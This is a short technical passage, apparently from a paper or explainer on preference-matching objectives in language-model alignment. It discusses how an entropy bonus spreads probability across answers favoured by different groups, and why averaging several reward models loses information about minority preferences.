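The new objective keeps several answers, whereas ordinary training with a beta of 0.1 would have given A more than 99.9% of the probability. But B, the minority's favourite, appears less than half as often as its support would warrant, and C, the compromise, appears more than twice as often as B. Whether this is acceptable depends on the aim, since both groups may be content with C. The result does not represent the groups' first choices proportionally, and changing α cannot make it do so, because B scores below C and therefore stays less likely than C at any positive α.

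A viewpoint ensemble still contains the missing information about which group wanted B. Xiao, Li and colleagues suggest combining preference matching with several reward models in future work. But if developers averaged those models' scores first, the entropy bonus could not recover that information.
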